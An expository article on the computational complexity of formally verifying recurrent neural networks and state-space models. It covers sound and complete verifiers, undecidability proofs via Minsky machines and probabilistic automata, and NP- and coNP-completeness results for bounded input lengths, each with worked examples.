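# Formal verification of recurrent and state-space models: why exact answers are hard to compute, and what is used instead

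## What it means to verify a recurrent or state-space model

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that it has a stated property, or to show that it does not. The property may be that a spam filter blocks every message containing a certain link, or that a text generator never ranks a certain word first. Unlike testing, which checks only some inputs, verification makes a claim about all of them. Formal methods were developed for programs that people write line by line. Bollig (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that a trained network also follows a precise sequence of instructions, so the same methods could in principle apply to it.

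Sequence models are difficult to verify partly because their input can be any length, unlike the fixed number of pixels an image classifier takes. A sequence model reads one item at a time, and even if every item comes from a small set, a proof has to cover infinitely many possible sequences.

### Recurrent networks and state-space layers

A recurrent neural network (RNN) carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from one item to the next. At step t it combines the previous state h_(t-1) with the current item x_t to get a new state h_t, and computes an output y_t from that:

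h_t = f(A·h_(t-1) + B·x_t + b)

y_t = g(C·h_t + c)

Training sets the matrices A, B, C and the vectors b, c, and a verifier treats them as constants. The functions f and g are usually non-linear. A common choice for f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network uses the same matrices at every step, so its only information about earlier inputs is in the hidden state. This plain form is called the Elman network. Bollig builds the theory on it and leaves aside more elaborate designs such as the LSTM.

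Before processing text, a language model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a finite vocabulary, and assigns each token a vector. The simplest assignment is one-hot encoding. If the vocabulary has m tokens, each token's vector has m entries, with a 1 in that token's position and 0 elsewhere.

State-space models (SSMs) also keep a hidden state, but they update it linearly. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, describe a layer by four parts: a starting state h_0, a function *gate* that turns the current input into a matrix, a function *inc* that turns it into a vector, and an output function φ. The layer computes

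h_t = gate(x_t)·h_(t-1) + inc(x_t)

z_t = φ(h_t, x_t)

An RNN applies its non-linear function inside the loop, so the result feeds the next step. An SSM layer only multiplies the old state and adds to it. Its non-linearity is in φ, which Alsmann and Lange take to be a small feed-forward network of ReLU units. This network computes the layer's output and does not change its state. One such layer is weak, so a model stacks several. An embedding function turns tokens into vectors for the first layer, each layer's output sequence z_1, z_2, … becomes the input to the next, and a last feed-forward network produces the model's output.

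In a time-invariant SSM, the gate is the same matrix at every step, whatever the input. In a gated SSM, it is a diagonal matrix that depends on the current input, so the current token determines how much of each coordinate's old value is kept. Mamba-2, a widely used SSM layer, is gated. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the Mamba-2 update as h_t = α_t·h_(t-1) + γ_t·B_t·x_t, where α_t is a number between 0 and 1, and the model computes α_t, γ_t and B_t from the current token. When α_t is small, the layer forgets quickly. The paper's own layer, also called Mamba-3, adds a term for the previous input and lets the gate rotate pairs of coordinates as well as shrink them, so its gate is not quite diagonal. The paper lists several large language models that combine such layers with a Transformer's attention layers, because an SSM's memory use, unlike a Transformer's, does not grow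 with the length of the text.

An RNN or SSM can classify a sequence by reading all of it and using only the output after the last item. Bollig's example is an email filter that computes a spam score and flags the message if the score passes a threshold the user chose. Alsmann and Lange use a stricter convention that is convenient for proofs, in which the model accepts a sequence if its final output is exactly 1 and rejects it otherwise.

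It can also generate text. The output after each token is then one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program around the model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model for another step.

### What a checkable property looks like

One cannot prove that "the filter works" because the claim is not mathematically precise. Bollig's example is an image classifier for animals. It is presumably correct when it recognises a dog as a dog, but proving this would require a mathematical definition of which pictures show dogs, and anyone with such a definition would have little need for the network.

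Properties that do have a formula tend to be narrower. Bollig gives several for ordinary feed-forward networks. Robustness means that the network gives every input x in a given set the same top class as every x' within distance ε of x. Fairness means that two applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender get the same decision. Two networks are equivalent on a set of inputs if they choose the same class for every input in the set, in which case a small network could replace a large one. For a network that controls a machine, the property often involves time. For example, whenever some quantity passes a critical threshold, it must fall back below that threshold soon afterwards.

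Two properties serve as examples for sequence models. The first, from Alsmann and Lange, is that the model rejects every input containing a symbol from a given set E of suspicious symbols. The second is that a generator never gives a forbidden token the top score, even in a tie, so after every sequence w some other token scores strictly higher.

That last property needs careful wording. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so in exact arithmetic no model that samples directly from its probabilities can satisfy "the model never produces the forbidden token". A model can satisfy "the forbidden token never has the top score" or "the forbidden token never has a probability above one in a million". The phrase "after every sequence" also includes sequences that no user would type and the model would never write by itself. Excluding them requires another formula that specifies which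 sequences count.

Nobody has a formula for harm, so verification cannot directly prove that a language model is never harmful. A proof has to use a checkable substitute, such as a list of forbidden tokens or the verdict of a second network that judges the text, and it does not show whether that substitute captures harm.

### From "is it safe?" to "does a violating input exist?"

A property of this kind requires some condition to hold for every input. An input for which the condition fails is called a violating input, or counterexample. Deciding whether the model is safe is therefore the same problem as deciding whether a violating input exists, with the yes and no answers swapped.

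The suspicious symbols show how to carry this through. Call the model S and write S(w) for its final output on the sequence w. The property is: for every w, if w contains a symbol from E, then S(w) is not 1. The negation is: there is a w that contains a symbol from E and has S(w) = 1. Both conditions can go into a single new model. Add one coordinate c to the hidden state, start it at 0, and let

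c_t = c_(t-1) + e(x_t)

where e(x_t) is 1 if the current symbol belongs to E and 0 if not. This is a legitimate SSM update with a gate of 1, and after the last symbol c counts the suspicious symbols in the input. If s is the old model's final output, let the new model output

ReLU(1 − |s − 1| − ReLU(1 − c))

This equals 1 exactly when s = 1 and c is at least 1, and a feed-forward ReLU network can compute it, since |s − 1| is ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(1 − s). The new model therefore accepts exactly the old model's violating inputs, so the old model is safe if the new one accepts nothing, and any input w that the new one accepts is a counterexample.

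The forbidden token can be handled in the same way. Let s be its score and m the highest score among the other tokens. ReLU units can compute m, because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. The output ReLU(1 − ReLU(m − s)) is 1 exactly when s is at least m, so a tie counts as a violation. Robustness compares two inputs, so one can run two copies of the model side by side on pairs of symbols and accept if the two sequences are close enough and the copies disagree on them.

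Each case reduces to satisfiability, the question of whether the model accepts any input at all. Alsmann and Lange study satisfiability instead of particular safety properties because it leaves out the details of the property and keeps the hard part of the problem. Their results on its difficulty therefore carry over to wider verification problems.

Working verifiers also start from the negation of the property they check. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly competition for neural network verifiers in which a specification file defines what would count as a counterexample. A tool proves the property by showing that nothing satisfies the file, and refutes it by finding something that does.

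A refutation needs only one input, which anybody can check by running the model. A proof must cover every input, and checking them one by one is infeasible even for short texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 sequences of length ten. Under the competition rules, a correct proof and a correct refutation each earn 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. When tools disagree, the true answer may be unknown, so the organisers put the burden on the tool that reports a violation. It must supply its counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it themselves, ignoring the output the tool recorded.

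### A model small enough to solve by hand

Take an SSM with one layer and a single number as its hidden state:

h_t = 0.5·h_(t-1) + x_t, with h_0 = 0 and every x_t equal to 0 or 1

The gate is 0.5 at every step, so the model is time-invariant, and inc(x_t) is x_t. An RNN with ReLU and the same weights has the same states, because no value here is negative. A violation means that h_t reaches 2. Applying the limit at every step is equivalent to applying it only at the last one, because a sequence that reaches it earlier can be cut off there, and the shortened sequence is also an input.

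Is the model safe? Writing out the recurrence gives

h_t = x_t + x_(t-1)/2 + x_(t-2)/4 + … + x_1/2^(t-1)

Every weight in this sum is positive, so changing any input from 0 to 1 makes h_t larger, and the worst input of length t consists of t ones. Its value is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^(t-1). Doubling that sum and subtracting the original cancels everything except 2 − 1/2^(t-1). The largest value the state can have after t steps is therefore

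2 − 2^(1−t)

which runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.9375 and so on. The distance to 2 halves at every step and is never zero. Over the real numbers the model is safe at every length, with no input left out.

It is safe, but the margin shrinks towards zero. After 30 ones the state is less than two billionths below the limit, and when a computer stores it in a limited number of bits, rounding can close the gap and change the answer.

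If the limit is lowered to 1.9, the model is unsafe, because the sequence 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 gives 1.9375. This can be checked with five additions. No single sequence can show that the model is safe when the limit is 2. Testing a million sequences without finding a violation would be consistent with the formula above but could not replace it.

### Sound, complete, terminating

A verifier takes a model and a property and may answer "safe", "violated" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the usual definitions of soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier answers "safe". It is complete if it answers "safe" whenever the property holds. A verifier should also terminate, meaning that it stops with some answer on every model it gets.

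Any of these properties is easy to achieve if the others don't matter. A program that prints "safe" for every model is complete and always terminates, and one that always prints "unknown" is sound and always terminates, but both are useless. In Communications of the ACM, Bertrand Meyer makes the same point with the example of a bank that prevents all credit card fraud by refusing every transaction.

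Another program tries all inputs in order of length and answers "violated" as soon as it finds a violating one. On the small model with the limit at 1.9, it stops after at most 62 sequences, the number of sequences of 0s and 1s with one to five items. With the limit at 2, it runs forever. It never wrongly answers "safe" and never raises a false alarm, but it is not guaranteed to terminate. It is also incomplete on safe models, because it never answers "safe".

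If that program has a time limit, it must return some answer when time runs out. Returning "unknown" keeps it sound, while returning "safe" makes it complete but unsound. Szász and colleagues note that the same is true of every heuristic search for bad inputs that reports a model safe when it finds none. Such a search is right about every safe model, because there is no bad input to find, but it may miss a bad input in an unsafe one.

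No program has all three qualities for every recurrent or state-space model when inputs can be arbitrarily long and arithmetic is exact. Which quality to give up depends on the use. For a safety claim it can hardly be soundness, because a wrong "safe" is the one mistake verification is meant to prevent. Meyer agrees that missed errors do more damage than false alarms, but adds from long experience with program checkers that "false alarms kill an analyzer" because people stop reading the warnings.

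"Sound" and "complete" have different meanings in different fields. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) tells users of code-checking tools that a tool is sound if it issues no false alarms and complete if it finds all violations, which is nearly the reverse of the usage above. Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between Sound and Unsound Static Analysis?* warns readers about this usage. The term "false positive" is also ambiguous. The glossary for *FAME* (2026), a method for explaining the decisions of neural networks, defines soundness as "no false positives", as the SEI does, but a positive in *FAME* is a proof that the property holds, while for the SEI it is a report that something is wrong.

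Meyer traces the confusion over "sound" and "complete" to an unstated choice of which outcome counts as bad. Suppose a tool wrongly decides that some piece of a program can never run. If the tool is a style checker that complains about dead code, it has raised a false alarm and is incomplete. If it belongs to a compiler that deletes dead code, it has deleted code that was needed and is unsound. Because the two words swap when the choice is reversed, it is safer to ask whether the method in a paper or tool can miss a violation and whether it can raise a false alarm.

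### Words for how hard a problem is

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources that the best possible algorithm needs. The problems here have yes-or-no answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, difficulty is a property of the whole problem, an infinite collection of cases, and not of any single case. The usual measure is the worst case, the most time or memory the algorithm needs on any input of a given size. Time is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Here the input is the model to be verified, together with any given limits on sequence length or precision.

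| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Reduction | A translation of each case of problem A into a case of problem B with the same answer. If the translation is quick, B is at least as hard as A. |
| NP | Problems where every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does a violating input of this short length exist?" is typical: the evidence is the input. |
| coNP | The same with "no" in place of "yes". "Is the model safe on all inputs of this short length?" is typical. |
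| PSPACE | Problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. |
| NEXPTIME | Like NP, but the evidence may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time. |
| EXPSPACE | Problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. |
| Undecidable | No algorithm gives the right answer in finite time on every case, whatever its resources. |

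NP and coNP both lie inside PSPACE, PSPACE lies inside NEXPTIME, and NEXPTIME lies inside EXPSPACE. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, and complete for the class if it is also in the class. (This sense of "complete" is unrelated to complete verifiers.) For feed-forward ReLU networks, which have inputs of fixed size, Bollig shows that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete for a broad family of properties, and deciding whether the network is safe is coNP-complete. No one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, though this is unproven.

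Undecidability is a stronger result than any of these, but people tend to read too much into it. It means that no single method can answer every case correctly and always finish. Particular cases may still be solvable. Meyer's example is the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever stop. It is undecidable, yet existing tools answer it correctly for very large classes of programs. Similarly, the small model above accepts inputs of any length, and a geometric series was enough to settle the question for it.

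## Why no algorithm can settle every case

Alsmann and Lange prove that no algorithm can decide satisfiability for every state-space model (SSM), that is, whether the model accepts any input. For each program of a very simple computer, they construct an SSM that accepts some input exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that decided satisfiability for every SSM could therefore decide whether each such program halts, which is known to be impossible.

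### A computer with two counters

The simple computer is a Minsky machine. It has two counters, which hold whole numbers from 0 upwards, and a finite set Q of program states, including a start state q0 and a final state qf. Each state has one instruction. Some instructions add 1 to a particular counter and move the machine to a particular next state. The others check whether a particular counter is zero. If it is positive, the machine subtracts 1 and moves to one state, and if it is zero, the machine moves to another. The actions are *inc*, *dec* and *ztest* (zero-test), each for counter 1 or counter 2.

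The machine starts in q0 with both counters at zero and halts when it reaches qf. Only one instruction applies at each step, so the machine has only one possible run, which either halts or continues forever.

Two counters are enough to imitate any program, though very slowly. One counter can represent three numbers a, b and c by holding 2^a·3^b·5^c, while the other provides scratch space for multiplying and dividing by 2, 3 and 5. The halting problem for Minsky machines is therefore as hard as the halting problem for programs in general, which is undecidable. If some program H always predicted correctly whether a given program halts, one could write a program that runs H on its own text and then does the opposite of what H predicts, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

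### A model that checks the record of a run

The SSM reads a record of an alleged run of the machine and checks whether the record is genuine, rather than executing the program itself. The alphabet has one symbol for each pair (new state, action) that occurs in the program. Every run begins in the same way, so a sequence of these pairs determines the state and the counters at every step.

The embedding turns the symbol (q, a) into a vector with 2|Q| + 9 entries. The vector contains two one-hot copies of the state q, a one-hot code for the action a (one of six possible actions), the change that a makes to each counter (+1, −1 or 0), and an entry, initially zero, that the model later uses to mark errors. Three layers then process the sequence.

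The counting layer has a gate with 1 in the two counter positions and 0 everywhere else. Its update adds the current vector to whatever the gate keeps, so the counter entries accumulate:

c_t = c_(t-1) + (change made by the action at step t)

The layer leaves the other entries unchanged. Its output vector at each position contains the current state, the current action and the correct values of both counters, provided every action so far was legal.

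The memory layer recovers the previous state, which the model needs in order to check that the step from one state to the next is in the program. Each state has its own entry in the one-hot code, so it is enough to remember one previous bit per entry. The update is

h_t = h_(t-1)/4 + x_t

where x_t is 0 or 1. Written out, h_t is x_t + x_(t-1)/4 + x_(t-2)/16 + …, and everything from the third term onwards adds up to less than 1/12. The value of h_t therefore always lies in one of four intervals:

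| Current bit | Previous bit | h_t lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 and 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 and 13/12 |
| 1 | 1 | 5/4 and 4/3 |

The intervals do not touch, so a small ReLU network can read off the previous bit. For example, with y = h_t − x_t, the network ReLU(6y − 1/2) − ReLU(6y − 3/2) outputs 0 for y up to 1/12 and 1 for y from 1/4 upwards. Dividing by 2 instead of 4 would not work, because a previous 0 preceded by a long row of 1s would give almost the same value as a previous 1 preceded by 0s, and the gap would shrink towards zero as the input got longer.

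The starting value of this layer encodes q0, so the first symbol also has a previous state. At each position, the layer's output network makes two checks. First, it checks that the program contains the step from the previous state, by the current action, to the current state. The program's steps form a finite table, and a ReLU network can reproduce any finite table exactly. Second, it checks the counter that the action concerns, which must not be negative after a *dec* and must be zero at a *ztest*. The error entry is positive if either check fails and zero otherwise.

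The error layer sums these entries with a gate of 1. Errors are never negative, so a later step cannot cancel an earlier error. The model can output ReLU(s − e), where e is the total and s is 1 if the last symbol's state is qf and 0 otherwise. This output is 1 if the record has no errors and ends in qf, and 0 otherwise.

The model therefore accepts exactly the records of halting runs. A program can build the model from a description of the Minsky machine. Every gate in the model is a fixed diagonal matrix, which makes it both time-invariant and a special case of a gated SSM. Satisfiability is thus undecidable for both classes.

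### Two runs by hand

An example machine uses only counter 1. In q0 it increments and moves to q1, and in q1 it increments and moves to q2. In q2 it decrements and stays in q2 if the counter is positive, and moves to qf if the counter is zero. Its run is *inc, inc, dec, dec, ztest*. The table follows this sequence through the model, and its fourth column gives the memory layer's value for the state q2.

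| Step | Symbol | Counter | Memory for q2 | Was the previous state q2? | Errors so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (q1, inc) | 1 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 2 | (q2, inc) | 2 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 3 | (q2, dec) | 1 | 1.25 | yes | 0 |
| 4 | (q2, dec) | 0 | 1.3125 | yes | 0 |
| 5 | (qf, ztest) | 0 | 0.328 | yes | 0 |

The memory values fall into all four intervals. At the last step, s is 1 and e is 0, so the model outputs 1 and accepts.

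The record (q1, inc), (q2, inc), (q2, dec), (qf, ztest) leaves out one of the decrements. Every step is in the program and the record ends in qf, but the counter is 1 at the zero-test. The counter check adds one error, so the output is ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 and the model rejects. The shorter record (q1, inc), (qf, ztest) has two errors, because the program has no zero-test in q1 and the counter is 1.

The alphabet here has four symbols, so there are 1,024 sequences of length five. The model accepts one of them and no sequence of any other length.

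If a single instruction is changed so that the decrement in q2 leads back to q1, the model accepts nothing, because the machine keeps incrementing the counter to 2 and decrementing it to 1 forever. The loop is obvious here, but in general, a verifier that certifies that such a model accepts nothing has to prove that an arbitrary program never halts.

### How much precision the proof needs

The proof needs much less precision than the infinitely fine real numbers of mathematics, which no computer has. After n steps a counter is at most n, so storing it takes about log₂ n bits. The error total also grows at most in proportion to n. The memory layer holds a fraction that keeps getting longer, but only the interval containing it matters. The four intervals still do not overlap if rounding pushes their upper ends out to 1/8, 1/2, 9/8 and 3/2, and Alsmann and Lange show that six bits are enough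 for this layer.

They conclude that satisfiability stays undecidable when the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length (or of the alphabet's size, if that is larger). Doubling the length requires one more bit. An input of a million symbols needs counters of about 20 bits plus a sign. With ordinary 64-bit integers, the construction would run for more than 10^18 steps without an error.

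The result would also hold if the rule accepted every final output above one half, rather than only an output of exactly 1, because the constructed model outputs either 0 or 1. The precision must still be allowed to grow without limit, however slowly, because with a fixed number of bits the counters eventually overflow and the problem becomes decidable.

### Recurrent networks and probabilistic automata

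The construction above stacks three layers, but an Elman network has only one recurrent layer. Bollig gives a different proof for this case, using probabilistic finite automata.

Such an automaton has finitely many states, and each letter it reads determines the probabilities of moving between them. A word's score is the probability that the automaton ends in one of the designated final states after reading the word. Computing the score only requires tracking the vector h of probabilities of being in each state. Reading a letter multiplies h by the letter's transition matrix P.

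An Elman network adds its input to the state, whereas the automaton needs the input to select a matrix. Bollig solves this by copying the automaton's states so that each copy can only be entered by one particular letter. The matrices of the different letters then never use the same entry, and their sum P fits into one weight matrix. The network computes, for each state j,

new h_j = ReLU( (P·h)_j + m_j − 1 )

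where m_j is 1 if the current letter is the one that leads into j, and 0 if not. When the letter matches, the last two terms cancel and the correct probability remains. When it does not match, the network subtracts 1 from a number that is at most 1, and ReLU turns the result into 0, which is again the correct probability. Given a threshold θ, the output applies the sigmoid function to the automaton's score minus θ, so it is at least 1/2 exactly when the score is at least θ.

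No algorithm can decide in general whether some word scores at least θ. The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. Each letter has two binary strings, one for the top row and one for the bottom, and the problem is to decide whether some non-empty word spells the same string in both rows. For example, if a has 1 on top and 11 below, and b has 110 on top and 10 below, then the word ab spells 1110 in both rows.

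A two-state automaton can turn a binary string into a probability. Let p be the probability that the automaton is in its final state, starting at 0. Reading the digit 0 changes p to p/2, and reading 1 changes it to p/2 + 1/2. For the string 1110, p becomes 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and finally 7/16, which is 0.0111 in binary, with the string's digits in reverse order after the point. A simple recoding of the puzzle makes every string begin with 1, which ensures that different strings give different fractions.

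One such automaton gives p₁ for the top row, and another gives p₂ for the bottom row. Combining them produces an automaton with score s = (p₁ + 1 − p₂)/2, which is 1/2 exactly when the rows agree. A further combination produces the score s(1 − s), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 only at s = 1/2. So some word scores at least 1/4 if and only if the puzzle has a solution. The word ab scores 1/4, or 16/64. The word a has p₁ = 1/2 and p₂ = 3/4, so it scores 15/64.

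This proof needs much more precise arithmetic than the one with counters. Every digit the automaton reads adds a binary digit to p, so exact computation needs precision that grows in proportion to the length. The final score falls short of 1/4 by (p₁ − p₂)²/4, which can shrink rapidly with length because two different strings of n digits can have fractions that differ by only about 2^(−n). With 30 digits the shortfall can be near 10^(−18), too small for standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic to distinguish the score from 1/4. The theorem holds for exact arithmetic, but on real hardware the networks in this proof would stop working as intended after a few dozen digits.

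### Networks that run the program themselves

Both proofs build on older work on what recurrent networks can compute. *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) showed that a network of fewer than 100,000 units can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each unit's value is cut off below 0 and above 1, so the network stores a counter with value s as the binary fraction 0.11…1 with s ones. Halving the fraction and adding 1/2 increments the counter, and doubling it and subtracting 1 decrements it.

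A year later, in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) reduced the network to 1,058 units by storing strings of binary digits directly. They encoded each string as a base-4 fraction using only the digits 1 and 3, which leaves gaps between the possible values for the same reason that the memory layer above divides by 4. The network takes about four steps to simulate each step of the Turing machine.

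Unlike the SSM above, these networks execute the program. The SSM is easy to evaluate on any single input, and the difficulty is in searching through infinitely many inputs. One of these networks can be hard to predict even from a known starting state with no further input. Siegelmann and Sontag note that no algorithm can decide in general whether a given unit ever takes the value 0, or whether the network ever reaches a state that no longer changes.

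Text generators run in a similar loop, because each token they choose becomes part of their next input. An SSM generating text this way can simulate the Minsky machine. Let the tokens be the pairs (new state, action), and let the counting layer keep the counters as before. The last token contains the machine's current state, so the output network can use it and the counters to give the top score to the correct next pair. If the surrounding program always picks the top token, the model writes out the machine's run, and it produces a token containing qf only if the machine halts. It is therefore also undecidable whether a given model, starting from a fixed prompt, will ever write a forbidden token, even though nobody chooses any input.

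The same kind of loop appears when a network controls something. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, study agents that observe an environment, keep a hidden state and act. They verify properties over time, such as "the pole always stays upright" or "the agent eventually reaches its target". They prove that no algorithm can decide all such properties, even when the environment's next state is just the agent's last action. The agent then sees its own output, so the system amounts to a recurrent network running by itself. A theorem from *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017), which studies ReLU networks as language models, implies that it is undecidable whether the first coordinate of the action ever exceeds a given number between 0 and 1.

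Hosseini and colleagues point out an error in an earlier undecidability proof for agents without memory. The proof built a step function, which jumps from one value to another, out of ReLU units. This is impossible because ReLU is continuous, and adding, multiplying or composing finitely many continuous functions always gives a continuous function.

### Violations can be found, but safety cannot always be proved

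Even when verification is undecidable, a program that tries all inputs in order of length will eventually detect any unsafe model, because it reaches each input after finitely many others. On a safe model, the same program may run forever.

The difficulty is knowing how long to search. No computable formula can take a model's size and give a length by which a violating input must appear if one exists. With such a formula, a program could test every sequence up to that length and stop with a certain answer, which would make satisfiability decidable, and it is not. So for any bound computed from model size, there are models whose shortest violating input is longer than the bound.

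A violating input proves that a model is unsafe, but some safe models have no proof of safety, however long. This holds for any proof system that is sound, meaning that no unsafe model has a valid proof of safety, and in which a program can check whether a given text is a valid proof. Suppose every safe model had a proof in such a system. A program could then alternate between two searches, one trying all input sequences in order of length to find a violation, and the other checking all texts in order of length to find a valid proof that the model is safe.

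The search through inputs stops if the model is unsafe, and the search through proofs stops if it is safe. Running both together would therefore decide satisfiability for every SSM. No algorithm can do this, so the supposed proof system does not exist, and every sound system leaves some safe models without a proof.

Any such system leaves infinitely many safe models without a proof of safety. If there were only finitely many, one could add an axiom for each stating that it is safe, and the new system would prove every safe model safe, which is impossible. Adding axioms can make more models provably safe, but others will always remain unproved.

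A sound verifier that always stops must therefore sometimes answer "unknown" about a model that is in fact safe.

### What the result assumes

The argument needs inputs of unlimited length, because a Minsky machine may run for any number of steps before halting, and the record of its run is as long as the run. If the alphabet is finite and the input length is bounded, there are finitely many sequences, and an algorithm can check them all, though this can take an enormous amount of computation.

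Undecidability also requires numbers that can grow. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that questions about a network of hard threshold units, each of which outputs only 0 or 1, are decidable because the network has finitely many states. Computer arithmetic with a fixed number of bits also limits any recurrent or state-space model to finitely many states, so questions about it are decidable too. The logarithmic result shows that very little growth is enough to make such questions undecidable again.

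Finally, the weights must be free to take whatever values the construction needs. The theorem concerns the class of all SSMs, including those built to check Minsky machines. The gates in the construction contain only 0, 1 and 1/4, but the counting layer needs a gate of exactly 1, because with 0.999 it would slowly lose the count. Whether training ever produces weights that behave like this is an empirical question that the proof does not address.

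## Limiting the input length

Undecidability depends on inputs of unlimited length, but the program around an SSM can reject any input longer than n tokens. Alsmann and Lange study the bounded problem of deciding, given a model and a number n, whether the model accepts some input of at most n tokens.

A "safe" answer to the bounded problem covers only inputs of length up to n. For example, the small model with gate 0.5 and a limit of 1.9 on its state is safe for n = 4 but not for n = 5.

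Checking every input would answer the question, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 inputs of length 100, far too many to check. Brute force still counts as polynomial for any fixed length n, because the number of inputs is the vocabulary size raised to the fixed power n. In the complexity results, n is therefore part of the problem instance, and the results describe how the computation required grows with n.

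The difficulty of verification depends on whether the length limit n is written in unary, which takes n marks, or in binary, which takes only about log₂ n digits.

### Guessing a word and running the model

If the length limit n is written in unary, the bounded problem is in NP. An accepted word of at most n symbols proves that the answer is "yes", and running the model once on that word checks the proof. Alsmann and Lange note that the number of operations in each layer grows linearly with the length of the word, so the check takes polynomial time.

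This argument bounds the number of operations but not the number of digits in each value. In a time-invariant SSM with exact arithmetic, each layer adds at most a fixed number of digits per step, so the check remains polynomial. In a gated SSM, one layer's output can set the next layer's gate. Multiplying n gates of about n digits each can produce a number with about n² digits, and another layer can increase this to about n³. The check is still polynomial if the number of layers is fixed or the hardware rounds.

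### Integer programming as a sequence model

To show that the problem is also NP-hard, Alsmann and Lange start from zero-one integer programming, which Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. An instance consists of a d × d matrix A of non-negative integers and a target vector b. The task is to find a vector v of zeros and ones with A·v = b, which means choosing columns of A, each at most once, that add up to b.

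The model's alphabet is the numbers 1 to d, and the symbol i means "choose column i". The hidden state has 2d entries, which all start at 0. The first d entries hold the sum of the chosen columns, and the other d count how often the word has chosen each column. The gate is the identity matrix, which keeps the whole old state:

h_t = h_(t-1) + (column x_t of A, one-hot vector of x_t)

After the last symbol, the output network tests whether the sum equals b and whether every count is at most 1. For whole numbers, small ReLU formulas can do both tests, giving 1 for yes and 0 for no:

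equals_b(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − b + 1) − 2·ReLU(x − b))

atmost_1(x) = ReLU(ReLU(2 − x) − ReLU(1 − x))

The network adds the results of the 2d tests and applies equals_2d to the total, so the model outputs 1 only if every test succeeds.

Take A = [[2,3],[1,4]] and b = (5,5). Column 1 is (2,1) and column 2 is (3,4). The model behaves as follows on the six non-empty words of length one or two:

| Word | Sum of columns | Counts | Accepted? |
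|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,1) | (1,0) | no |
| 2 | (3,4) | (0,1) | no |
| 1 1 | (4,2) | (2,0) | no |
| 1 2 | (5,5) | (1,1) | yes |
| 2 1 | (5,5) | (1,1) | yes |
| 2 2 | (6,8) | (0,2) | no |

The word "1 2" takes the state from (0,0,0,0) through (2,1,1,0) to (5,5,1,1), which passes all four tests. This word corresponds to the solution v = (1,1). The counts would matter if the target were (4,2). The word "1 1" would reach that sum even though no set of distinct columns adds up to it, and the model would reject the word because it uses column 1 twice.

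An accepted word never repeats a symbol, so it has at most d symbols, and setting the limit n to d excludes no solution. Constructing the model takes polynomial time. Its identity gate is fixed and diagonal, so the bounded problem with a unary limit is NP-complete for time-invariant and gated SSMs. No entry of A is negative, so a recurrent network with ReLU units and the same weights has the same states. The problem is therefore just as hard for recurrent networks with this output network attached.

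The problem also remains hard without extreme weights. If the largest entry of A is m, every entry in a sum of distinct columns is at most d·m. The problem is NP-complete even if A contains only zeros and ones and b only ones, a special case called exact cover.

### Proving that no violation exists

Deciding whether a model is safe on all inputs of up to n tokens is coNP-complete. A violating input within that length is a short proof that the model is unsafe, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every safe model.

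Some safe models have a short proof of safety. For example, if every entry of A is even and b contains an odd number, no selection of columns adds up to b, which proves that the model accepts nothing. Other safe models have no such pattern. When length is unlimited, some safe models have no proof of safety at all. Under a length limit, every safe model can be proved safe by listing its output on every allowed word, but that list is exponentially long. If every safe model had a proof of polynomial length that a computer could check in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

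### A limit written in binary

A length limit is normally written in binary, where a million takes 20 digits and each further digit doubles the limit. A violating input can then be far longer than the problem description. At 16 bits per token, an input of a million tokens takes 16 million bits. Guessing an input and running the model on it still works, but both the input and the run may be exponentially long in the size of the problem description. Alsmann and Lange therefore place the binary version of the problem in NEXPTIME instead of NP.

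Writing the length limit in binary instead of unary does not make any particular model harder to check. Complexity classes measure the time or memory needed relative to the size of the question, so which result is the better guide depends on whether the model or the length limit is larger. A language model with billions of weights has a description far longer than a limit of a million steps written in unary, so the unary result suits it well. For a controller with a few hundred weights that has to run for a billion steps, the number of steps dominates, and the binary result is more informative.

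The known lower bound for the binary version depends on the type of SSM. For gated SSMs, Alsmann and Lange prove PSPACE-hardness by translating temporal logic formulas into models. A satisfiable formula of size s has a satisfying word of length at most s·2^s, and that limit takes only about s + log₂ s binary digits to write.

For time-invariant SSMs they prove only NP-hardness, using the integer-programming construction. The translation from logic does not carry over because one of the logic's operators requires the model to keep a stored bit while some condition holds and clear it when the condition fails. A gated SSM does this by multiplying the bit by 1 or 0, depending on the current input, but a time-invariant SSM multiplies by the same matrix at every step. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, conjecture that no time-invariant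 SSM can express this operator.

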